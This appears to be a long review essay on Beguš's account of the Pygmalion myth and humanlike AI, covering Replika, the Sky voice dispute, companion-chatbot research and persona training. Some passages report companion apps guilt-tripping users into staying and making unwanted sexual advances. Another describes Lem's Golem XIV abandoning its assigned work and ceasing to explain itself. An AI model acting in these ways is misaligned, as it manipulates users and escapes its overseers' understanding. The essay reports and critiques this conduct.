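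Hanson had also made robots of Albert Einstein and the novelist Philip K. Dick. Another of his robots, BINA48, is a likeness of Bina Aspen Rothblatt, a Black woman whose wife, Martine Rothblatt, commissioned it. Unlike Pygmalion, who couldn't stand real women, Martine Rothblatt ordered a copy of a woman she already loved. Sophia's makers usually leave the back of its head transparent so that the electronics show, a strange choice for a machine meant to pass for human.

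Of the machines Beguš discusses, the chatbot Pyggy has the best-documented link to Shaw and the least commercial importance. Kory Mathewson and Piotr Mirowski built it for improvised theatre, named it after Pygmalion, and said that Shaw's play and *My Fair Lady* had partly inspired it.

### Samantha, Replika and the Sky voice

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) has influenced the industry more openly than Ovid or Shaw. Theodore, whose marriage has just ended, writes love letters for other people for a living. He installs an operating system called Samantha, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. She organises his life and takes an interest in whatever interests him, but she is also funny and sometimes surprises him, and they fall in love. Because she has no body, she finds a woman to stand in for her in bed, but Theodore stops the encounter. Later he learns that she is talking to 8,316 others and is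 in love with 641 of them. Then all the operating systems leave. Samantha tells him that their relationship is like a book she deeply loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and that she can no longer live in his book.

Beguš sees Samantha as a perfected companion whom the film presents as human almost throughout. She says even the ending has a human motive, because Samantha leaves a relationship that no longer fulfils her. Beguš thinks the book speech shows how hard it is to express a nonhuman point of view. This reading seems slightly hard on the film, because Samantha is sincerely in love with 641 people at once, which is fairly nonhuman, and much of Theodore's pain comes from judging that by human rules. Samantha also ends up much like Shaw's Eliza, who learns until she no longer needs her teacher and then leaves.

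Technologists seem to have taken more from the love affair in *Her* than from how it ends. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said, "We wanted to build Her." The quote is direct evidence that fiction gave at least one designer a goal, though it may not show that fiction caused the design. It also concerns a 2013 film, which belongs to the Pygmalion paradigm only because Beguš puts it there.

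Replika also grew out of a chatbot that Kuyda built from the old messages of a close friend who died in 2015. The response to that chatbot led to Replika's launch in 2017. Another story in Beguš's book fits this origin better than Ovid's does, because the man in it turns to an artificial woman out of grief, not out of any objection to real ones. In versions from several peoples of the Pacific Northwest, a widower carves an image of his dead wife. In the Tsimshian version, he speaks to the image when he comes home from hunting, then answers for her, explaining that she can't come out because the yarn is twisted round her fingers.

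In 2024 *Her* became the subject of a public dispute between Johansson and OpenAI. Johansson said that OpenAI had asked to use her voice for ChatGPT and that she had refused. In May the company demonstrated a new version of its voice assistant, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". One of the assistant's voices, Sky, struck Johansson and many others as "eerily similar" to her own. Altman replied that the voice wasn't Johansson's, that OpenAI had never intended it to resemble hers, and that the company had cast Sky's voice actor before contacting Johansson. He apologised for communicating badly, and OpenAI withdrew the voice.

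Beguš writes that Altman suspended Sky after Johansson went public, but OpenAI had announced the pause shortly before her statement. The Washington Post then reported that casting records and the agent of the actress who voiced Sky supported the company's account, and that nobody had asked the actress to imitate Johansson. So there is little evidence that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice. But Altman plainly wanted people to think of the film, and his post is better evidence of this than any resemblance between the voices.

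### Always on your side

In 2023 Replika's sign-up page promised a companion that was "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side." Beguš objects that such a companion has no side of its own. It has no plans the user might disrupt, and it can't tire of anyone. She thinks a relationship needs both parties to shape it, whereas the user's bond with such a companion is a projection. She borrows the scholar Hannah Zeavin's term "auto-intimacy" for addressing oneself through something nonhuman.

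Beguš sees some value in auto-intimacy. She writes sympathetically about Vauhini Vara, who used a language model to write about her sister's death, and about the film *Lars and the Real Girl*, in which a whole town humours a man's attachment to a doll until he recovers. She objects to companies selling the projection as a relationship. Anita Harris wrote in the New York Times that a chatbot "might be there for me, but would never be here for me," after it enthusiastically agreed to meet her at a bar and nobody came.

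In a Serbian short story by Zoran Nešković, from a 1989 anthology, a cosmonaut travels with an android whose program makes her his lover. He grows tired of seeing only himself in her and frees her from the program so that she can love him by choice. She tells him to go away and says he disgusts her. A companion able to choose its user could also refuse, so no company could promise that it would always be on the user's side.

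Beguš leaves out the company behind the chatbot, or at least says too little about it. Ovid's sculptor owns his statue, but a Replika user rents a character that the company can change overnight. In February 2023 Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Some users felt they had lost a partner, and the next month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Beguš quotes a user who said, around the time of these changes, that she preferred her chatbot to men because "a robot has no bad updates" and because "I'm in control".

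Beguš also describes the user as Eren from Turkey, but in the article she cites, by Sangeeta Singh-Kurtz, Eren is the chatbot, and the user who made him is Rosanna Ramos, a woman in New York. The error matters because Beguš defines Galateas as female and says that male creations don't count. Ramos designed an ideal man because real men came with "baggage, attitude, ego", which is almost exactly Pygmalion's complaint with the sexes reversed.

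### Galatea's point of view

Beguš told Nautilus that the Pygmalion myth is "a male fantasy". The Institute of Network Cultures' *Lovotics* (2025), a short history of AI companionship, compares the sculptor to Men Going Their Own Way, an online movement of men who give up on women. In her book, Beguš contrasts this fantasy with nineteenth-century poems that women wrote in the statue's voice, including those by Frances Sargent Osgood (1850), Eliza Calvert Hall (1879) and Elizabeth Stuart Phelps Ward (1884). Ward's Galatea asks for a moment to think before she comes to life, wonders whether to give up "Repose eternal for a woman's lot", and then reluctantly obeys.

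These poems are less uniform than Beguš's account of a feminist revolt suggests. Osgood's statue is thrilled and announces, "I love, and therefore live." Hall's statue calls life a burden but says she would have chosen it for the sake of love. The angrier Galateas mostly come later, such as Genevieve Taggard's in 1929, who wants to be marble again. The earlier poets asked what the statue gains, a question Ovid never asked.

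Nobody has good reason to think that Siri minds running errands, so the question can't be asked of an assistant in quite the same way. But Ward was writing about wives, not statues. If her argument applies to machines, it is because they resemble women and may make women's supposed willingness to serve and please seem natural.

Lelia Erscoi, Annelies Kleinherenbrink and Olivia Guest make this the centre of *Pygmalion Displacement* (2023), their term for a process in which people humanise AI while dehumanising women. They propose questions for any given system, such as whether it has a feminine form, whether it takes over work that people think of as women's, and whether its promoters set it against real women. Most of these questions concern what a product looks like and what it does to people, so one can answer them without knowing whether its designer knew the Pygmalion myth. Beguš is mainly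 interested in what designers imagined, which is harder to prove. Guest's *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026) offers a more general scheme, in which a technology can displace human mental work harmfully, replace it neutrally or enhance it. On that scheme, a female voice wouldn't be enough to show displacement without evidence that women had lost something.

The Conversation's *Why is AI mostly female* offers a rival, psychological explanation for the female voices. It suggests that designers use femininity to make an inhuman object seem more human. People tend to credit women with more warmth, which would make a female machine easier to accept. This explanation doesn't depend on myth, although two thousand years of stories about obliging women could be one reason people hold the stereotype.

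### What companion chatbots do to their users

Albert Eulenburg introduced Pygmalionism in 1895 as a medical term for sexual desire for statues, when very few cases were known. One of the standard cases was a newspaper report of a gardener who fell in love with a statue of Venus in a park, and the sexologist Havelock Ellis added an episode from a work of fiction by Heinrich Heine. Beguš cites a later scholar, Murray White, who found no properly documented case in Ellis's writings. Beguš extends the word to any love of a humanlike artefact, and sometimes to the making of one. Love of humanlike artefacts is now common enough to study.

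Many users customise their companions, as the myth would predict. Replika lets them choose a name, a face and a kind of relationship, and Ramos gave Eren the looks of a cartoon hero. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, analysed about 1,500 popular posts from an online forum. Some posters described setting out to find a partner, but more described drifting into a relationship while using a chatbot for something else. ChatGPT, a general assistant, came up far more often than Replika. The posters who drifted into relationships resemble Higgins more than Pygmalion, because they didn't set out to make an ideal lover. Higgins started with a practical project and found that he had grown accustomed to Eliza's voice.

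The clearest evidence against Beguš comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, by about as much as talking to another person and by more than watching videos. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. A companion with no perspective of its own can apparently still reduce loneliness, at least for a week, the length of their longest experiment.

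Longer use looks worse in a study by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned people to different voices and topics, but participants decided how long to talk, so people who were already lonely may have talked more. The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness on a given evening and still, over months, take up time that someone would otherwise have spent with friends.

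Some of the harm comes from companions that are too forward. CREST's *Artificial intelligence and gendered security* describes unsolicited sexual advances that left users who wanted no romance feeling violated. De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to companion apps, more than a third of the replies tried to keep them there, for instance by making them feel guilty for leaving. One app they tested never did this, so companion apps can avoid it. Neither behaviour fits a passive Galatea very well, though a chatbot that pleads with its user to stay is probably serving the company's interests.

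Companies have become more careful about presenting their products as people, but many products are still presented as characters. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok an animated companion named Ani, a young woman with blonde pigtails who flirts with the user. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the model behind the voice demonstration, listed anthropomorphism and emotional dependence among the risks. Since January 2026 a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and to remind users they know to be children at least every three hours. Disclosure should help people who would otherwise be deceived, as some of ELIZA's first users were, but it would not have helped Weizenbaum's secretary, who already knew that ELIZA was a program.

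## Did the myth shape the machines, and should they be less humanlike?

Beguš argues that fiction gives people shared scripts for artificial people, and that AI became humanlike partly because the builders of talking machines drew on these scripts. In her view, humanlike machines mislead their users and keep designers from thinking of other things to build, so designers should conceive of AI as something nonhuman and build it that way. This conclusion doesn't depend on the history. Humanlike chatbots could be a bad idea even if the myth had influenced none of their makers, and its influence alone wouldn't make them a bad idea.

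Beguš's argument is also only about machines that use language, which she thinks the public mistakes for the whole field of AI. She mentions protein structure prediction as the kind of achievement that these machines overshadow, so a protein program that isn't humanlike doesn't count against her argument.

### How much the stories explain

A few builders are on record as borrowing from fiction. Weizenbaum took ELIZA's name from Shaw, David Hanson modelled Sophia partly on Audrey Hepburn, and Replika's founder said she wanted to build *Her*. Most other links, such as the one between Higgins's errands and Siri, are resemblances that Beguš or another scholar noticed afterwards.

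Even a documented borrowing from the myth may have nothing to do with making a machine humanlike. In 1975 the computer scientist David Canfield Smith gave the name Pygmalion to a programming system in which people worked with small pictures on a screen. The system was an ancestor of the desktop icon and didn't imitate a person. Beguš discusses a similar case, a 1986 article called "Pygmalion at the Interface", in which Slator and colleagues compared a good software interface to a teacher who builds up a pupil's vocabulary until the pupil no longer needs him. They quoted Higgins telling Eliza that she is free. Beguš comments that this is exactly what happened with AI, because machines became free and able to learn, but she reverses the article's comparison, in which the machine is Higgins and the user is Eliza.

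Ideas also travelled from science to fiction. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be largely a communication system. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After the film came out, many people thought ELIZA was like HAL. Beguš says fiction and science feed each other "incessantly". That seems right, but it makes it hard to argue that the stories came first.

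Humanlike AI also has more ordinary explanations. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and people were the obvious example to copy. Language models learn from human writing, so they sound like human writers. People already know how to talk, so conversation is a convenient way to operate a computer. Lonely people will also pay for a machine that keeps them company. Beguš doesn't try to estimate how much the myth mattered compared with these other influences.

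Turing is an awkward case for Beguš. He wanted a machine to match people only in conversation, which he chose for the practical reason that an interrogator can ask about almost any subject. He found the rest of the likeness distasteful. In a 1951 radio talk, he hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, and compared the likely results to artificial flowers.

Comparing countries raises a bigger problem for the idea that the myth shaped the machines. Beguš says that the West resists humanlike machines much more than China or Japan does, and she ranks the Chinese companion chatbot Xiaoice as slightly more popular than Replika. But the best-known Pygmalion stories are mostly English, French, German and American. If the myth were a major cause, we would expect the most enthusiasm where people had told the story most. She could reply that such stories turn up nearly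 everywhere, since she cites versions from the Silk Road, North Africa and the Pacific Northwest. But something that every culture shares can't explain why one country took to these machines and another hesitated. Such widespread stories would instead suggest that the stories and the machines have a common cause, which is that people everywhere like the idea of a companion made to order.

Some reviewers have taken the causal claim further than Beguš usually does. Nana Ariel, in the journal *AI & Society*, reads the book as arguing that literature's relationship with AI is "constitutive", and describes literature as a precondition of the technology. Ling Zi, quoted on the publisher's page for the book, calls cultural narratives "infrastructural determinants of technical design". Both mean this as praise. But a precondition is something AI couldn't have developed without, and the documented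 borrowings, which are some names, a face and a film, were far from necessary to it.

### Could any machine fail to fit?

Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical general-purpose computer in the 1830s, should have counted as an exception to the Pygmalion paradigm. As a boy he visited an inventor's workshop and saw two silver figures of women, each about a foot high, one of which danced with a bird on its finger. He later bought the dancer, displayed it at home beside his calculating machines, and had friends make clothes for it. Beguš concedes that his computer was purely for calculation, meant to take the tedium and errors out of mathematical tables. But she also writes that his childhood encounters with these figures prepared the ground for the Pygmalionesque ideas in Turing's 1950 paper. Babbage designed a computer that was nothing like the dancer, even though he was very fond of it.

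The paradigm also covers many other cases. Erasmus Darwin's stammer and Mabel Bell's deafness qualify because an inventor was trying to make up for a loss. King Midas's daughter qualifies in reverse, because she turns from flesh into gold. Male creations aren't supposed to count as Galateas, but Beguš credits Frankenstein's creature with a first "in the history of Galateas". A category this broad can suit a literary critic who is collecting variations on a theme, but it is much less useful as a causal explanation. If making, teaching, curing, desiring and controlling all count, hardly any machine that deals with people could be evidence against the myth's influence.

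Other old stories fit parts of the evidence better. Mary Shelley called Frankenstein a modern Prometheus, after the Titan who made people out of clay and stole fire for them. In her 2026 interview with Nautilus, Beguš calls the novel a "counter-story of creation without responsibility". It fits a company that releases a system and disowns the results, whereas Ovid's sculptor never disowns his statue. The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure whose maker brings it to life with written words. It obeys people, so it is closer than Ovid's statue to a program that runs on written instructions, but unlike a chatbot it can't speak.

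The philosopher Shannon Vallor prefers the myth of Narcissus, who falls in love with his own reflection because he takes it for someone else. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that today's AI systems reflect the record of what people have already said and done, and that we mistake the reflection for another mind. In Ovid's version, Narcissus is loved by Echo, a nymph who can only repeat the ends of other people's sentences. Together, Narcissus and Echo come close to describing ELIZA, which repeated people's remarks back to them as questions. Beguš's complaint that users of companion chatbots bond with a projection fits Narcissus better than Pygmalion, who is the better comparison for someone like Weizenbaum's secretary, because she knew that ELIZA was a program.

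### The *Experimental narratives* study

Beguš has also tried to measure how strongly the myth influences people and language models. In *Experimental narratives* (2023), she asked both to continue one of two story openings. In one, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it, as in Ovid. In the other, somebody else falls in love with the artificial human, as in many medieval versions. Neither opening specifies anyone's gender.

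The human stories came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, named after Kempelen's fake chess player. Beguš collected 125 stories for each opening on 11 June 2019, before workers could easily have a language model write for them. The 250 writers were all Americans with English as their first language, and their median age was 33. Eight of them wrote reflections instead of stories, and another eleven responses included material copied from the web. On 17 March 2023, she had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 40 stories each on their default settings. In May 2024, she added 50 from Meta's Llama 3 and looked at GPT-4 again. A journal published the study that October, Jason Pohl reported in a University of California news article.

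Beguš compared the stories' themes, their characters' gender, sexuality and race, what they borrowed from other fiction, and how well they worked as stories. She used logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome, to see what predicted the artificial human's gender. The writer's age, gender and education made no clear difference, but the artificial human was less often female when the opening made its maker and its lover different people. GPT's stories followed the same pattern.

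In the human stories, the artificial human was female 69 per cent of the time, and the creator was a woman only 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4 made the creator a woman in 21 of its 40 stories. A quarter of its stories had a same-sex couple, compared with 7 per cent of the human ones, and one had a three-way relationship. GPT-3.5 wrote no same-sex couples and often left its characters without a gender. The descriptions were more traditional. Across the two GPT models, the stories mentioned the intelligence of artificial men and artificial women 21 times each, but they mentioned the women's beauty 19 times and the men's three times. The GPT stories never mentioned race. The human writers gave their characters more varied races, but mostly because a questionnaire asked them to, so the comparison isn't fair.

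Beguš told Pohl that these results show how developers' choices can override the values in a model's training data. She infers this from the stories, without direct evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-4, but it is probably true. If so, it counts against her larger thesis. OpenAI released the two models within a few months of each other, and the second model's stories largely dropped a division of roles that had lasted two thousand years. If developers can bring about that change, the myth does not constrain them very strongly.

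The human stories varied more as fiction than the machines' did. Eleven dealt with grief and 25 with loneliness. One began, "Sam didn't know she wasn't human." In another, which the writer said he had adapted from a Buddhist tale, a woman designs the perfect man and a man designs the perfect woman, and the two creations meet while shopping and leave together. GPT's stories usually had a brilliant scientist in a gleaming city with no recognisable culture, some disapproval from society, and a moral about love knowing no boundaries. Beguš found Llama 3's stories almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. The weaker human stories were no better than the machines', though, and prompting mattered. The scholar Christoph Heilig got much livelier scenes from a customised GPT-4, including one of an android tasting fresh bread, and Beguš judged his results as good as the better human stories.

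Companies have since replaced the models behind these findings several times, but the sameness seems to have persisted in newer ones. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and found that each tended to repeat itself and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. This supports one of her findings on a much larger scale, but it doesn't replicate her experiment, because it didn't use her openings or test for the myth.

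The stories can't confirm the "pervasive presence" of the Pygmalion myth in the collective imagination, as Beguš concludes they do, because her openings already described making an artificial human and falling in love. To find out how often the motif arises unprompted, she could ask for stories about a new invention, for example, and count how many include a love affair. Her questionnaire is more informative. Asked what had influenced them, ten writers named *Her*, eight named *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that escapes from its maker, and six named *Frankenstein*. *Pygmalion* seems to have come up once, as did Narcissus.

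### What a less humanlike machine would be

Beguš wants to change the design because she believes the illusion of a person always breaks in the end and, while it lasts, limits what designers attempt. In Nautilus she complains that AI has settled into a "single marketable form". She would like writers to have tools that support their decisions, instead of a chatbot that produces large amounts of text for them to sort through. James Dobson, in a review that the publisher quotes on Beguš's page, says that many critics have objected to treating machine intelligence as humanlike. He thinks her book stands out for arguing that stories warn of the disappointments and disasters that follow.

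Her favourite examples of the alternative come from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In his *Golem XIV*, the American military builds a computer to plan its wars. It becomes far more intelligent than its makers, loses interest in strategy, and lectures scholars on how little humanity matters in evolution. It has no fixed personality and adopts one only to deal with people, and eventually it stops talking to them. (Beguš dates the work to 1978, but Lem published the first part in 1973 and the full book in 1981.) Samantha in *Her* also leaves, but she explains herself to her boyfriend first.

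Lem also drew a graph in which computers adopt human languages and then develop their own, which people can't understand. Beguš told Nautilus that generative adversarial networks already do this, because they encode information in silences. This seems overstated, since a hidden code that helps a network with its training task is much less than a language. *Golem XIV* is also a slightly odd argument for nonhuman AI, because its machine abandons the work it was built for and then stops explaining itself, which is close to what AI safety researchers are trying to prevent.

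K Allado-McDowell's *Pharmako-AI* (2020) is a more practical model. Allado-McDowell wrote it with GPT-3, an early large language model, by typing passages, letting the model continue them, and responding to the results. Beguš admires the book because its author explored what was nonhuman in GPT-3's language. She contrasts it with an essay by the German novelist Daniel Kehlmann, who tried writing with a program called CTRL and was mostly disappointed, in her view because he wanted a humanlike partner. His expectations may have mattered, but GPT-3 was also about a hundred times larger than CTRL, which is probably a better explanation. Her view has separate support in the fact that the original GPT-3 had no helpful-assistant character and its text could go in almost any direction. Companies later trained much of that strangeness away.

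Beguš exempts learning from her criticism. Engineers train networks roughly as Higgins trains Eliza, but she doesn't count this as imitating people, because learning was never unique to people. She adds that a network can sound human while producing its speech in a "profoundly nonhuman" way. This is reasonable, but it leaves designers less to change. If the machinery is already nonhuman, and users will see a person in it whatever anyone does, her advice mostly concerns the name, the voice, the invented biography and the promise to always be on your side. She mentions Paro, a robot seal that has done well in nursing homes. Its success suggests that designers can drop the human likeness and keep much of the comfort, although people get attached to the seal too.

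### The case for a humanlike character

Some AI developers now defend humanlike character on technical rather than romantic grounds. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic argue that to predict human writing, a network has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training then picks out one character, the assistant, and refines it. On this account a language model behaves like a person by default, and the researchers say they wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't. This challenges Beguš, who treats modeling machines on humans as a choice that designers could have made differently.

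Anthropic adds a safety argument in its constitution for Claude. People have long experience of humanlike minds and almost none of alien ones, so the company is wary of making AI less humanlike than it has to. In the same document, Anthropic also encourages Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that needn't resemble humans or the AIs of fiction. Beguš could endorse this second point as it stands.

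Which side is right depends on how far a model's character governs what it does. If the character governs the model's actions, what people know about one another will help them predict the model, and a decent character is a safeguard. If it governs only how the model talks, it resembles Eliza's accent at Mrs Higgins's tea party, which convinces everyone but gives them little idea of what she will say next. Not all developers side with Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person, because users will come to believe that it is conscious.

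Fiction can also affect machines through training data, even if no engineer has read the story. In the Nautilus interview, Beguš shares the computer scientist Hany Farid's worry that models trained on *The Terminator* and HAL may learn that this is how an AI is supposed to act. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested something similar in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several language models from scratch, varying the amount of text about AIs behaving badly or well in each model's training data. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut their rate of bad choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent.

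This is better evidence that writing about AI can shape machines than anything in the history of Siri or Sophia. But the documents weren't love stories, so they don't show that the Pygmalion myth had any effect. The Anthropic researchers recommend adding more admirable AI characters to the training data. That would be useful work for the artificial humanities, but it would mean writing more stories about humanlike machines.
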